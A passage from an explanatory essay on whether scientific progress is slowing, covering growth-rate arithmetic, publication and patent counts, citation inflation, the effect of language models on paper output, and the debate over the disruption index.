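# Is scientific progress slowing? How the competing measures work and what they show

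## What "slowing" can mean

Scientific progress is the growth of what people know about the world and what they can do with that knowledge. Historians, economists and scientists have tried to measure its pace since at least the 1960s, and over the last fifteen years or so much of that work has been about whether the pace is falling. Specialists in bibliometrics count papers, patents and the citations between them. Economists track productivity, and engineers plot the cost of a solar module or the number of transistors on a chip.

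Different measures of scientific progress over the same decades give different answers. The number of papers doubles about every twelve years, according to *Could AI slow science?*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. Chips and solar modules have improved exponentially for decades. Yet a citation-based index of how "disruptive" new papers are has fallen, and the American economy, which ought to benefit from this research, grows more slowly per head than it did in the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use "slowing" to mean at least three different things.

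### Yearly gain, growth rate and progress per researcher

"Slowing" can mean that each year adds less than the year before, such as a smaller rise in crop yields or life expectancy. It can also mean that the growth rate is falling. The growth rate is the yearly gain divided by the level already reached, so it can fall while the gain stays the same. A third meaning is that progress continues at the same pace but takes more and more researchers to sustain.

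An index that starts at 100 and rises by 10 points every year grows by 10% in the first year. Ten years later it stands at 200, and another 10 points is a gain of only 5%. At 400, it is a gain of 2.5%. The growth rate keeps falling even though the index rises by the same amount each year and its graph is a straight line.

A steady growth rate produces an exponential curve, in which the quantity doubles at regular intervals. At 2% a year, doubling takes about 35 years. Doubling every two years, as Moore's law for chips is usually stated, requires growth of about 41% a year.

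The distinction matters for real figures. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, gives the growth of US GDP per head (the value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year, divided by its population). Between 1948 and 1973 it rose, after inflation, by some 2.5% a year. The pace dropped to around 2% for the rest of the century and has been close to 1.4% since 2000. On those rates, an index set at 100 in 1948 gains roughly 3.4 points a year in the first period, 4.8 in the second and 5.2 since. So the growth rate fell by almost half while the yearly gain went up. The number of US researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s, which means that progress per researcher fell whether one counts in percent or in points. (GDP moves for plenty of reasons besides research, so this is an illustration of the arithmetic more than a verdict on science.)

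Progress per researcher can also fall while nothing else does. Suppose a technology doubles in performance every two years and its research staff doubles every four. These invented figures start with a performance of 100 and a staff of 100:

| Year | Performance | Researchers | Gain over the next year | Growth rate | Growth per 100 researchers | Gain per 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
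| 0 | 100 | 100 | 41 | 41% | 41% | 41 |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | 166 | 41% | 21% | 83 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 400 | 663 | 41% | 10% | 166 |
| 20 | 102,400 | 3,200 | 42,415 | 41% | 1.3% | 1,325 |

The growth rate stays constant, but growth per researcher halves every four years, falling to a thirty-second of its starting value after twenty years. Measured in points gained rather than percentage growth, each researcher's contribution doubles every four years. So whether these researchers are getting worse or better at their jobs depends on the unit.

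### Percentages or points?

Economists who study research productivity usually divide a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers, and they find that it takes rising research effort to hold growth steady. A reasonable objection is that this compares a percentage with a head count. In *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander reports that many people at a conference raised this objection with Michael Webb, one of those economists. Webb answered that a discovery improves a technology by a percentage. If a new material lets engineers make transistors 5% smaller along one dimension, then 5% more of them fit on the chip, whether it held a hundred before or a million.

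That seems right for chips. It need not be right everywhere, and for whole economies there is evidence against it. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compare two models of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that growth in capital and labour does not explain. Leaving out random noise, and writing *A* for productivity and *t* for years, the models are:

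- exponential: *A*(*t*) = *A*(0) × (1 + *g*)^*t*, where each year adds a fixed percentage *g*;
- additive: *A*(*t*) = *A*(0) + *bt*, where each year adds a fixed amount *b*.

They find that the additive model fits the United States better than the exponential one. With productivity set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 every year. That was 2.5% growth at the start, but after forty years productivity had doubled and the same increase was only 1.25% growth. After sixty years it was 1%. An economist who expects exponential growth sees this falling rate as a slowdown that needs explaining, but it is what steady additive growth produces.

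Data eventually show which pattern holds, but this takes a long time when growth is slow. Jones and his co-authors work through a simple case. Two paths start at 1 and at first grow by the same *g* a year, one exponentially and the other in a straight line. After *t* years the gap between them is e^(*gt*) − 1 − *gt*. If growth is 2% a year and the measurements have 1% random noise, the gap takes about ten years to reach twice the size of the noise. At the 41% a year of Moore's law, it takes well under a year. This is partly why people argue much less about the shape of the curve for chips than for productivity.

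Alexander also argues, more broadly, that falling progress per researcher should surprise nobody. The American economy grew about 2% a year in 1930 and now has about 25 times as many researchers. If growth scaled with their number, it would now be 50% a year, which he says no one ever expected. But some economists did expect a version of this. In the model that won Paul Romer a Nobel Prize in 2018, growth is proportional to the number of researchers, and Ritter writes that data from post-war America completely contradict that prediction. Whether the fall looks alarming therefore depends on whether it is compared with Romer's model or Alexander's expectation. Alexander concedes that calling the pattern normal does not explain it.

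### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The measures also differ in what they count. Input measures cover the people, money and hours that research uses. Output measures cover what it produces, such as papers, patents and designs. Outcome measures cover what changes in the world as a result, such as cheaper energy or longer lives. Progress per researcher divides an outcome, or sometimes an output, by an input.

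Two designs add equally to a count of outputs even if their outcomes differ greatly. *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (Cowen and Southwood, 2019) contrasts two inventions. Leonardo da Vinci drew a flying machine with flapping wings in 1485, and it had essentially no effect on anyone's life. The heavy mouldboard plough made the hard soils of northern Europe much more productive between the 9th and 13th centuries and fed a great many people.

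Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction, between what they call "production" and "progress". Their example is plate tectonics, the theory that the continents move. Earlier geologists tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and more papers on cooling would never have led them to the right theory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it quite possible for the number of papers to grow exponentially while understanding, which is harder to measure, stands still. They find it very clear that progress is declining relative to inputs, but are less sure what is happening to total progress.

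Outcome measures come closer to what people care about, but they lag behind research because an invention changes lives only once people use it. Cowen and Southwood cite estimates that spindles, invented in 1779, took an average of 130 years to spread across countries, while the internet took 6. Productivity in a given year therefore depends partly on research from decades earlier and on how fast firms copy one another.

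Whether outcomes are slowing also depends on whose outcomes are counted. World GDP rose from well below $10 trillion in 1965 to over $80 trillion by the time Cowen and Southwood wrote, and it was still growing at 3 to 4% a year even as growth per head slowed in the richest countries. They conclude that the answer depends on how much weight one gives to totals versus averages per head. Much of that growth came from countries such as China and India adopting existing technology, which is very good for the people who live there but is weak evidence of new discoveries.

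A related distinction is between science, which in the narrow sense produces knowledge, and technology, which produces things that work better or cost less. Each helps the other, but a better theory of the early universe adds almost nothing to GDP, and a factory can cut its costs for years by tinkering, without any new science. Cost curves and productivity figures are therefore mostly evidence about technology, while citations and prizes are mostly evidence about science. *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 1*, by the science journalist John Horgan in *Scientific American*, describes a meeting whose organisers asked everyone whether science was slowing down, offering the answers "Yes", "No" and "Other". Biologists there pointed to new tools such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes, and insisted that discovery was speeding up. Horgan accepted their findings but asked what they had done for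 patients, citing gene therapy as a disappointment. He chose "Other" because he thought some fields, including psychiatry, may be going backwards.

### A short history of the question

Modern measurement starts with *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), by the historian of science Derek J. de Solla Price. Price found that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early 18th century, as Pendlebury recounts in *Science's Go-Go Growth*. Price also remarked that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. That share follows from the doubling and is not particular to the 20th century. If the number of people who have ever been scientists doubles every 15 years, it grows eightfold in 45 years, so seven-eighths of them (87.5 percent) began work within the last 45 years, and most of those are still living.

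Price also saw that this growth could not continue, since scientists would eventually outnumber people. It would have to follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve and level off. His forecast was about the size of science, its inputs and outputs, and left open whether discovery itself would slow. Horgan's *The End of Science* (1996) made the stronger claim that the great discoveries were running out.

The next wave of worry came from economics. Cowen and Southwood trace it through the investor Peter Thiel, who complained that the technology industry had promised flying cars and delivered 140 characters (then the length limit of a message on Twitter), and Cowen's own book *The Great Stagnation* (2011). Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, then argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that the innovations of the industrial era were a one-off and that later ones would never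 matter as much. These writers meant a slowdown in growth rates, mostly American ones. Their concern had some official support, because the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both lowered their forecasts of productivity growth.

In 2018 Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen brought the argument back to science. Their *Atlantic* article, *Science is getting less bang for its buck*, asked why research had become so much more expensive without matching gains in understanding. Slowing in this sense means less progress per dollar. The essay *Science is getting harder* gives a careful version of this worry, that a discovery of a given "size" takes more effort than it used to. This is a much weaker claim than that science is about to end.

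Opinion changed in 2026, as AI systems began to solve open problems and speed up parts of research. The subtitle of Joshua Rothman's *Is Science Accelerating?* (2026), in *The New Yorker*, reads, "Until recently, experts thought it was slowing down." *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), by the economics writer Noah Smith, describes signs of a speed-up already, though Smith calls the results so far minor and preliminary and thinks it is far too early to look for them in productivity. The heads of AI companies expect much more. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) reports an estimate by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into 5 to 10, which would mean a tenfold rise in yearly progress.

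Evidence on how scientists work is more modest. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed over 600 scientists. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, that they spent most of that time on more research, and that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. Hours saved are an input, and the backlog is a reason to doubt that outcomes will rise in proportion.

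Smith's case for optimism is also mainly about inputs. Human researchers are scarce and take decades to train, whereas a company can add AI researchers by building more data centres. If that is right, yearly progress could climb steeply even while each unit of research effort achieves less. Ritter, writing less than a month after Smith, still describes science as slowing, but in the sense that a standard amount of labour or money produces less, so the two essays are compatible. Progress per researcher would become an awkward measure, however, because it could fall sharply if AI agents were counted as researchers and rise sharply if only humans were.

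## Counting papers, patents and citations

Counting papers is the oldest and easiest way to measure science. Researchers choose a database, decide which kinds of document to include and how to divide credit among co-authors, then add up the records for each year. These choices can change the measured annual growth rate by several percentage points.

### Databases and the long-run growth of papers

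The Web of Science, which grew out of the citation indexes that Eugene Garfield founded in the 1960s, is the most selective of the large databases. Its records go back to 1900 and fall into 44 document types, including reviews, notes and news items. Scopus, which the publisher Elsevier launched in 2004, covers more of the social sciences and humanities. Digital Science, the company that runs Dimensions, includes as much as it can, such as book chapters and preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review). Microsoft Academic used the Bing search engine to find papers on publishers' websites. In early 2019 it held 212 million items, 77 million of them with no document type. It also listed patents as a type of publication, so a count of its publications would have included patents unless the researcher removed them. The free catalogue OpenAlex took over much of Microsoft Academic's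 data when that service closed, and many of the largest studies now use OpenAlex.

In *Growth rates of modern science* (2020), Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz combined all of these except OpenAlex to estimate how fast the literature has grown since the 17th century. A single exponential curve gives growth of 4.10% a year, which doubles the literature every 17.3 years. Separate curves for each period fit better, with growth of 2.87% a year up to the Napoleonic Wars, 5.62% until 1881, 3.78% through the depressions and world wars, and 5.08% since 1952, which doubles the literature every 14 years. An S-shaped curve like the one Price predicted fits worse than the exponential one, and their data, which end in 2018, show no levelling off.

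Their figures describe the cumulative stock of papers, meaning everything that has appeared up to a given year. The growth rate of this stock is a poor guide to recent changes because it reacts slowly. If the stock has grown by 5% a year for a long time and the yearly number of new papers then stops rising, the stock still grows by 4.8% the next year and by 3.2% ten years after that.

Estimates of growth depend as much on the method as on the period. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, an earlier paper with the same main title, used the Web of Science in two ways. Counting its publications from 1980 to 2012 gave growth of about 3% a year, while counting the works those publications cite gave 8 to 9% for recent decades. The second method misses papers that nobody cites any more, so it probably understates early output and overstates growth. The twelve-year doubling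 that Narayanan and Kapoor quote implies about 6% a year, which is between the two estimates.

For the last decade, yearly totals are more useful. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues, 2024) counted only articles in journals indexed by both Scopus and the Web of Science, a deliberately strict test, and found a rise of 47%, from 1.92 million in 2016 to 2.82 million in 2022. The paper gives the growth rate as about 5.6% a year, apparently by spreading the 47% over seven years. The period has only six yearly steps, which makes the rate 6.6%. More recently, *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) put the total at about 3.5 million journal articles a year in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine. It defines the total differently, so the two papers' figures can't be combined to calculate growth. It also attributes part of the recent acceleration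 to databases widening their coverage and including more conference papers and preprints.

### Who gets the credit

A paper with five authors can add one paper to each of five publication lists, or a fifth of a paper to each. The first rule is whole counting and the second is fractional counting. For the total number of papers in the world the choice makes no difference, but for output per researcher it can reverse the trend. In this invented field, papers double while the number of people writing them grows two and a half times:

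| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in a year | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Authors on each paper | 2 | 5 |
| People who published | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Papers per person, whole credit | 2 | 4 |
| Papers per person, fractional credit | 1 | 0.8 |

Scientists' publication lists are twice as long as they were, but each scientist accounts for a fifth less of the literature. A university that hires by the length of these lists takes only the first change into account.

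Researchers studying eating disorders published about six times as many articles in 2010–2014 as in 1980–1984, according to *Productivity trends and collaboration patterns*. The number of authors grew almost tenfold, from 2,111 to 20,145, so articles per author fell by more than a third.

In *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, Fanelli and Larivière (2016) measured the output of individual researchers across science, or at least Western science. To avoid confusing people with the same name, they kept only authors with three or more initials, a combination that two people almost never share. They followed 41,427 researchers who began publishing between 1900 and 1998 through their first fifteen years. The number of papers per researcher was stable or rising in every discipline, but the number of co-authors rose faster. The number of papers divided by the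 average number of co-authors peaked in the first half of the century and then declined, and since 1980 it has been flat or falling in most disciplines. Researchers who started in 1998 were first author on two fewer papers than those who started in 1950.

Dividing a researcher's paper count by the average team size is a rough shortcut. For someone with one solo paper and one nine-author paper, adding the fractions gives 1.1 papers, but the shortcut gives 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. This would have exaggerated the decline as very large teams became more common. The first-author count avoids this flaw and also shows no general rise, so the broad finding seems safe, but the count only covers people who started by 1998.

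Most of the growth in papers over the 20th century therefore came from growth in the number of scientists, so the paper count for that period is closer to a measure of input than it looks. Hanson and colleagues found that after 2016, by contrast, the number of articles grew far faster than the numbers of new PhDs and working researchers, so something else was raising the count.

### Splitting, special issues and paper mills

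Authors can get more papers out of the same work by splitting it up, a practice known as salami slicing. The smallest slice a journal will take is called the "least publishable unit". *Evaluation by Citation* cites a 1981 commentary in *Science* which noted that papers were getting shorter and that scholars preferred four short ones to one long one. However, *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL*, a study of a European molecular biology laboratory, mentions reports that the typical biology article now contains more data than it used to. The amount of work in a paper therefore varies, and nobody has a good way to correct for this.

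Fanelli and Larivière found that researchers are not producing more once co-authors share the credit. They therefore think the fear that pressure to publish has flooded the literature with sliced and trivial work is probably wrong or at least exaggerated. But the same result would appear if researchers split their work into more papers and added one another as co-authors. *Beyond genuine collaboration* (2026) cites evidence for something like this, with authors now spreading their effort over more joint papers a year while full papers per author have fallen.

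Under "gold" open access, the author pays a fee and anyone can read the article, so publishers earn more with every paper they accept. Hanson and colleagues found that five publishers contributed over 70% of the increase in articles between 2016 and 2022. MDPI contributed about 27%, Elsevier 16% and Frontiers 11%. Elsevier grew mostly by running more journals, while MDPI and Frontiers published many more papers in a small number of journals.

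They did it largely through special issues, in which a journal invites papers on a theme and often leaves the editing to guests. By 2022 most articles at MDPI, Frontiers and Hindawi appeared in special issues. MDPI took about 37 days on average from submission to acceptance, against 72 at Frontiers, 83 at Hindawi and more than 130 at the other publishers in the sample. These times also became more uniform. That is suspicious because careful review should produce very uneven times, since a reviewer may ask for months of new experiments on a mouse study but only an afternoon's rewriting of a theoretical paper. Rejection rates fell at MDPI but rose at Frontiers, and across publishers they had no clear relation to growth. Open access alone does not explain the pattern, since PLOS and BMC also charge authors but did not move to special issues.

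The study had practical effects. The University of Exeter, where Hanson works, reports that the Swiss National Science Foundation stopped paying fees for special-issue articles and that Finland's federation of learned societies moved many MDPI and Frontiers journals to its lowest grade.

Paper mills go further, producing fake or worthless papers and selling places on the author list. Wiley bought Hindawi in 2021 and decided in 2023 to retire the brand after paper mill scandals. *Tortured phrases* (2021), named for the odd wording left behind when software paraphrases copied text, describes how such cases come to light. It also reports 40 overlapping blocks of 20 or more papers with the same submission, revision and acceptance dates in the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. Paper mills mainly harm the people who rely on their papers. Sobkowicz thinks they distort the overall counts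 only to a limited extent, and Hanson's numbers support that. Hindawi published about 155,000 articles between 2016 and 2022, roughly 1% of the total, so the growth rate would hardly have moved even if all of them had been fake.

### What language models did to the count

Large language models make papers much easier to write. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect on output using 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. To build a detector of LLM-written text, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract it flagged. They then compared each adopter's output before and after adoption with that of similar non-adopters, leaving out core AI fields, which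 were growing fast anyway.

After adoption, output rose by 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences). Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, up to 89%, presumably because writing in English had been hardest for them. As its authors acknowledge, the study does not establish that the models caused the rise. Someone having a productive year posts more abstracts, which gives the detector more chances to flag one, so "adoption" would often be dated to the start of a busy spell even if the models had no effect. But the data end before models could search the literature and run analyses, so the effect could now be much larger.

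The same study found that the extra papers may not be as good. Among preprints posted since 2023 that showed no sign of AI help, those in more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted preprints from the same period, those in more complex prose were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Complex prose has traditionally been weak evidence of careful work, but in AI-assisted papers it may be evidence of careless work.

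In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues ran a classifier over 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, that used AI methods, mostly older machine learning, with language models appearing only at the end of the period. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. The advantage persisted when they compared scientists with similar early careers, though some of the threefold difference in papers surely reflects differences in who takes up new tools.

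To measure breadth, they used a model that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together, and measured the "diameter" of equal-sized samples. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. They describe this as a contraction of science's focus, but the result only compares two groups of papers. AI papers were under 1% of the literature, so AI cannot yet have narrowed science as a whole by much. Its pull towards subjects with plenty of data could matter more as that share grows.

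The newest counts, from arXiv itself, show monthly submissions rising from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Growth was about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. On 1 October arXiv began limiting how many papers each person could submit. Torres (2026), in *No. 028* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, gives the limit as two a month. ArXiv still received 42,000 papers in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). This is perhaps unsurprising, because a limit of two affects only the most prolific submitters, and co-authors can take turns submitting.

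Some reported surges turned out to be mistakes. In high-energy theory, a search for December 2024 gave 780 papers and one for December 2025 gave 1,192, which led to speculation on a physics blog that AI was writing them. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, noticed that the search dated each paper by its most recent version. Fowlie simulated the effect for a field that posts a steady 250 papers a month, with authors revising them about six months later. The current month contains both its own new papers and revisions of old ones, while past months have lost papers to later dates. The latest month therefore always shows a surge, even though the field isn't growing.

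The economist who blogs as paulgp dated papers correctly and found much smaller changes. Between 2022–2024 and 2024–2026, annual growth on arXiv rose from 14% to 19% in economics and from 9% to 14% in statistics, and stayed at 18% in machine learning. These two-year averages would understate a jump that came late in the period. The results do not contradict Boboris, whose figures are for new submissions and so avoid the revision problem. Growth also varies by category. According to Torres, arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew about sixfold in two years, though some of that may come from authors choosing a different label for the same work. At engrXiv, a smaller server for engineering, preprints rose from about 640 in 2024 to nearly 1,200 in 2025, and engrXiv (2025) attributes part of the rise to AI-generated spam.

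Nobody can tell from the counts how much of the growth is new knowledge. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, reviewed the evidence and found clear gains in the number of papers and in citation share, but ambiguous or negative results for novelty and breakthroughs.

### Patents

A patent is primarily a legal right, though it also records an invention. Before a patent is granted, an examiner must judge that the invention is new, useful and not obvious to a specialist, and that the application explains it well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. In return, the owner can stop others from making or selling the invention, usually until 20 years after filing. The examiner does not judge whether the invention is better than existing ones or whether it will sell, and most patents earn their owners little or nothing.

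Firms also file patents for reasons that have little to do with protecting a product. A chip maker may hold thousands mainly to deter rivals from suing, since it could use them to countersue, and two such firms often end up licensing their whole portfolios to each other. Other firms patent around a competitor's product to block its next version. Some good inventions are never counted because the firm would rather keep the method secret than publish it in a patent. These habits differ by industry. A drug may depend on a handful of patents and a smartphone on many thousands, so a country's total rises when its industry shifts from chemicals to electronics, even if its engineers are no more inventive.

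Changes in law and policy can also affect patent counts. The US patent office granted about 62,000 patents for inventions in 1980 and about 354,000 in 2019. In 1982 Congress sent patent appeals to a single new court, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which favoured patent owners more than the regional courts had. In 1998 that court made it much easier to patent business methods, and in 2014 the Supreme Court made it harder again. About half of the 2019 patents went to applicants outside the United States, so the total is not a measure of American invention. In the late 1980s Japan began to let applicants put several related claims into one patent, so one patent could cover what had previously required several. Chinese local governments subsidised filings for years, until the national patent office ordered them in 2021 to phase out the payments.

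Comparing patent counts within one industry over a period when the rules stayed the same avoids some of these problems. So does counting only inventions patented in several countries, since owners have little reason to pay several sets of fees for an invention they think is worthless. Patents can also be weighted by the citations they receive from later patents, as is done with papers. The same cautions apply to patents per dollar of research spending.

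### Citation inflation

A citation is some evidence that another researcher found a paper useful, so weighting papers by citations should make a count a better measure of knowledge. But the supply of citations grows every year, which Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, compare to a government printing money. The number of citations made in a year is the number of papers published, *n*, times the average length of their reference lists, *r*. The paper estimates that *n* grows by 3.3% a year and *r* by 1.8%, so total citations grow by about 5.1% a year and double every ln 2 ÷ 0.051 = 13.6 years. The average reference list had 9 entries in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s.

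Growth in the number of papers adds citations but also spreads them over more papers, so the average paper gains little. Longer reference lists do raise the average. Consistent with this, the number of citations that put a paper in the top 1% rose from about 55 in 1965 to about 125 in 2005. That is 2% a year, close to the growth of reference lists and far below the 5.1% growth in total citations. A paper with 100 citations was well inside the top 1% by the 1965 standard but outside it by the 2005 one. The effect is larger for a university that adds up all its citations, which needs 5.1% more every year just to keep its share of the world total.

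Self-citation also complicates citation measures. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations in a year to the articles it published in the previous two, and it counts the journal's citations to itself in full. Another index, the Scimago Journal Rank, limits how much any single source can contribute. Hanson and colleagues divided a citation average like the impact factor by the Scimago Journal Rank and called the ratio "impact inflation". It was significantly higher at MDPI and Hindawi than at the other publishers, and MDPI's journals cited themselves most. Some self-citation is justified, as when a Canadian fisheries journal cites its own earlier work on Canadian fish. Impact factors have also risen across publishers generally, partly because reference lists have grown longer.

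Fields differ in how much they cite, so a very good mathematician can have fewer citations than an ordinary cell biologist. Citations also take years to arrive, which makes the most recent papers look worst. The usual remedy is to count only the citations a paper receives in its first five years. That gives every paper the same time, but as Petersen and colleagues point out it does nothing about inflation, since five years of reference lists in 2005 contained far more entries than five years in 1965. (They argue that this biases the disruption index, the subject of the next section.)

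Language models are starting to affect citations as well. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after authors adopted the models, they cited works that were about four months newer and slightly less famous. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one invented reference per 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, against one per 2,828 in 2023. A typical paper has a few dozen references, so the invented ones are far too few to change any total, but they suggest that some authors have stopped checking what they cite.

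### Goodhart's law and the case for normalised counts

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Salami slicing and mutual citation are examples in science, where researchers produce more of what hiring committees reward. Evaluators also often ask whether a paper appeared in a journal ranked in the top quarter. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018) reports that by 2016 these journals published 51.3% of all journal papers, while the bottom quarter published 8.66%, so appearing in a top-quarter journal no longer set a paper apart from most others.

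Bibliometricians generally defend normalised citation counts rather than raw ones. An analyst divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type, so 30 citations where the average is 15 gives a score of 2. Normalising corrects for inflation, delay and field differences, and fractional counting divides credit for a paper among its co-authors. At the molecular biology laboratory mentioned above, researchers' average number of articles did not change between cohorts, while the number of authors per article more than doubled from 1995 to 2020. On a fractional count, this looks like a steep fall in output per researcher. But the newer articles scored higher on normalised citations, so the laboratory may have been putting more work into each one.

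Normalising citations against the world average for each year is reasonable for comparing laboratories, countries or people within a field. It does not help measure the pace of science as a whole, because the world average is 1 in every year by definition. If all papers became half as useful overnight, the average normalised score would stay the same. Economists can correct prices for inflation because a litre of milk was much the same in 2005 as in 1965, but no one has found a similarly constant unit for papers.

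## The disruption index

A paper can collect citations by replacing older work or by adding to it, and a citation count does not distinguish between the two. In 2017 Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed a way to separate them for patents by looking at what else the later patents cite. If later patents cite a new patent but not the ones it drew on, it has probably replaced them. If they cite both, it has probably strengthened the older line of work. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied the method to scientific papers in 2019. Most researchers now call the measure the disruption index or the CD index, with C for "consolidating" and D for "destabilizing" or, in later work, "disruptive".

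### How the score works

To score a paper, an analyst collects every later work that cites the paper or anything in its reference list. Some of these works cite the paper and none of its references (F). Others cite the paper together with at least one of its references (B), and the rest cite only the references (R). The score is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

It is +1 when everyone cites the paper and ignores what came before it, and −1 when everyone cites it together with its predecessors.

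| Situation | F | B | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 |
| One of the references becomes popular | 6 | 2 | 32 | 4 ÷ 40 = 0.1 |
| The database loses the reference list | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 |

In the second row, 20 more works cite something in the paper's reference list, and the score halves even though the paper and the works citing it are unchanged. In the third row, the paper has no recorded references, so the two works that cited both the paper and its references appear to cite only the paper. The twelve others drop out of the calculation, and the score rises to the maximum. A paper with no recorded references always scores exactly 1 if anyone cites it, and has no score if nobody does. Much of the debate about the index is over how often the situations in the second and third rows occur in real data.

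The index includes R because a paper that most of its field ignores has disrupted little, even if the few papers that cite it cite nothing older. Some researchers still prefer a version without R, usually written CD-nok because other notations use k for R.

Most studies count only the citations a work receives in its first five years, so a paper from 2026 will not have a complete score until 2031. The index therefore cannot yet show any effect of language models on science, and many of the studies below cover work only up to about 2010.

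### The 2023 result

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (*Nature*, 2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk calculated the index for 45 million papers published from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. The average score fell in every major field. In *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences*, Newig, Rose and colleagues (2026) report that the average for papers fell from 0.54 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.20 to 0.00 in the life sciences. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, put the overall drop at around 90%.

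However, the absolute number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same. Both findings can be true because the literature grew so fast. If the number of such works is constant while the number of papers published grows by 5% a year, their share halves every 14 years. So even if the index is exactly right, the paper shows a slowdown in disruptive work per paper and per researcher, but not in the yearly supply.

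Park, Leahey and Funk also checked the trend against the wording of titles, which does not depend on citations. They calculated the share of distinct words among all the words in a year's titles, and the share of word combinations that no earlier title had used. Newig and colleagues give the changes between 1945 and 2010:

| Field | Distinct words | New word combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences and biomedicine | 0.18 → 0.04 | 0.59 → 0.31 |
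| Physical sciences | 0.30 → 0.05 | 0.67 → 0.34 |
| Social sciences | 0.22 → 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.35 |
| Technology | 0.34 → 0.04 | 0.82 → 0.33 |

These falls are large, but both shares tend to drop as a literature grows, because a bigger body of titles repeats more words and leaves fewer new combinations for later titles to use. The text evidence would be more persuasive if it came from samples of equal size.

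Other checks used citation data. The decline also appeared in four more databases (JSTOR, the American Physical Society's journals, Microsoft Academic Graph and PubMed) and in alternative versions of the index. It persisted when the three researchers used a regression to adjust for the number of references, and when they compared the results with networks whose citations had been shuffled at random. They judged changes in citation practice an unlikely cause, but warned that the CD index was still "a relatively new index of innovative activity" (quoted in Bornmann et al., 2024, *In search of innovative potential*).

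The headline finding spread more widely than that caution. The business school INSEAD, where Park works, reports that more than 300 media outlets covered it and that it informed congressional hearings and White House speeches. It also entered Flemish innovation policy. Curry and Waltman note that the Trump administration cites the finding in its recent policy paper *Science – A New Golden Age*, part of a controversial attempt to restructure American research funding.

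### The exchange in *Nature*

Vincent Holst and four co-authors at two Belgian universities sent *Nature* a critique in 2023, which the journal published on 12 August 2026 with a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk (2026). Both sides had posted their arguments much earlier. The critics' preprint, by Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), is titled *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. In the milder published title, artefacts "can partially drive" the decline.

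The critique began with an error in the 2023 paper's histograms of scores, which were made with a version of the plotting software seaborn that had a bug and dropped the highest values without warning. Drawn correctly, the histograms have a spike at exactly 1, which contains 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, the preprint of their reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) accept that the two histograms were wrong. They point out that their averages had always included these works, but the critics had objected to including them.

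The missing papers were only about 4% of the 22.5 million that the critics plotted from Web of Science, the main database in the 2023 study. They still strongly affect the average, because each scores 1 while most papers score close to 0. If 4.3% of papers score 1, they add 0.043 to the average, and Park and colleagues report an average score of 0.040. The other 96% of papers would therefore average about zero.

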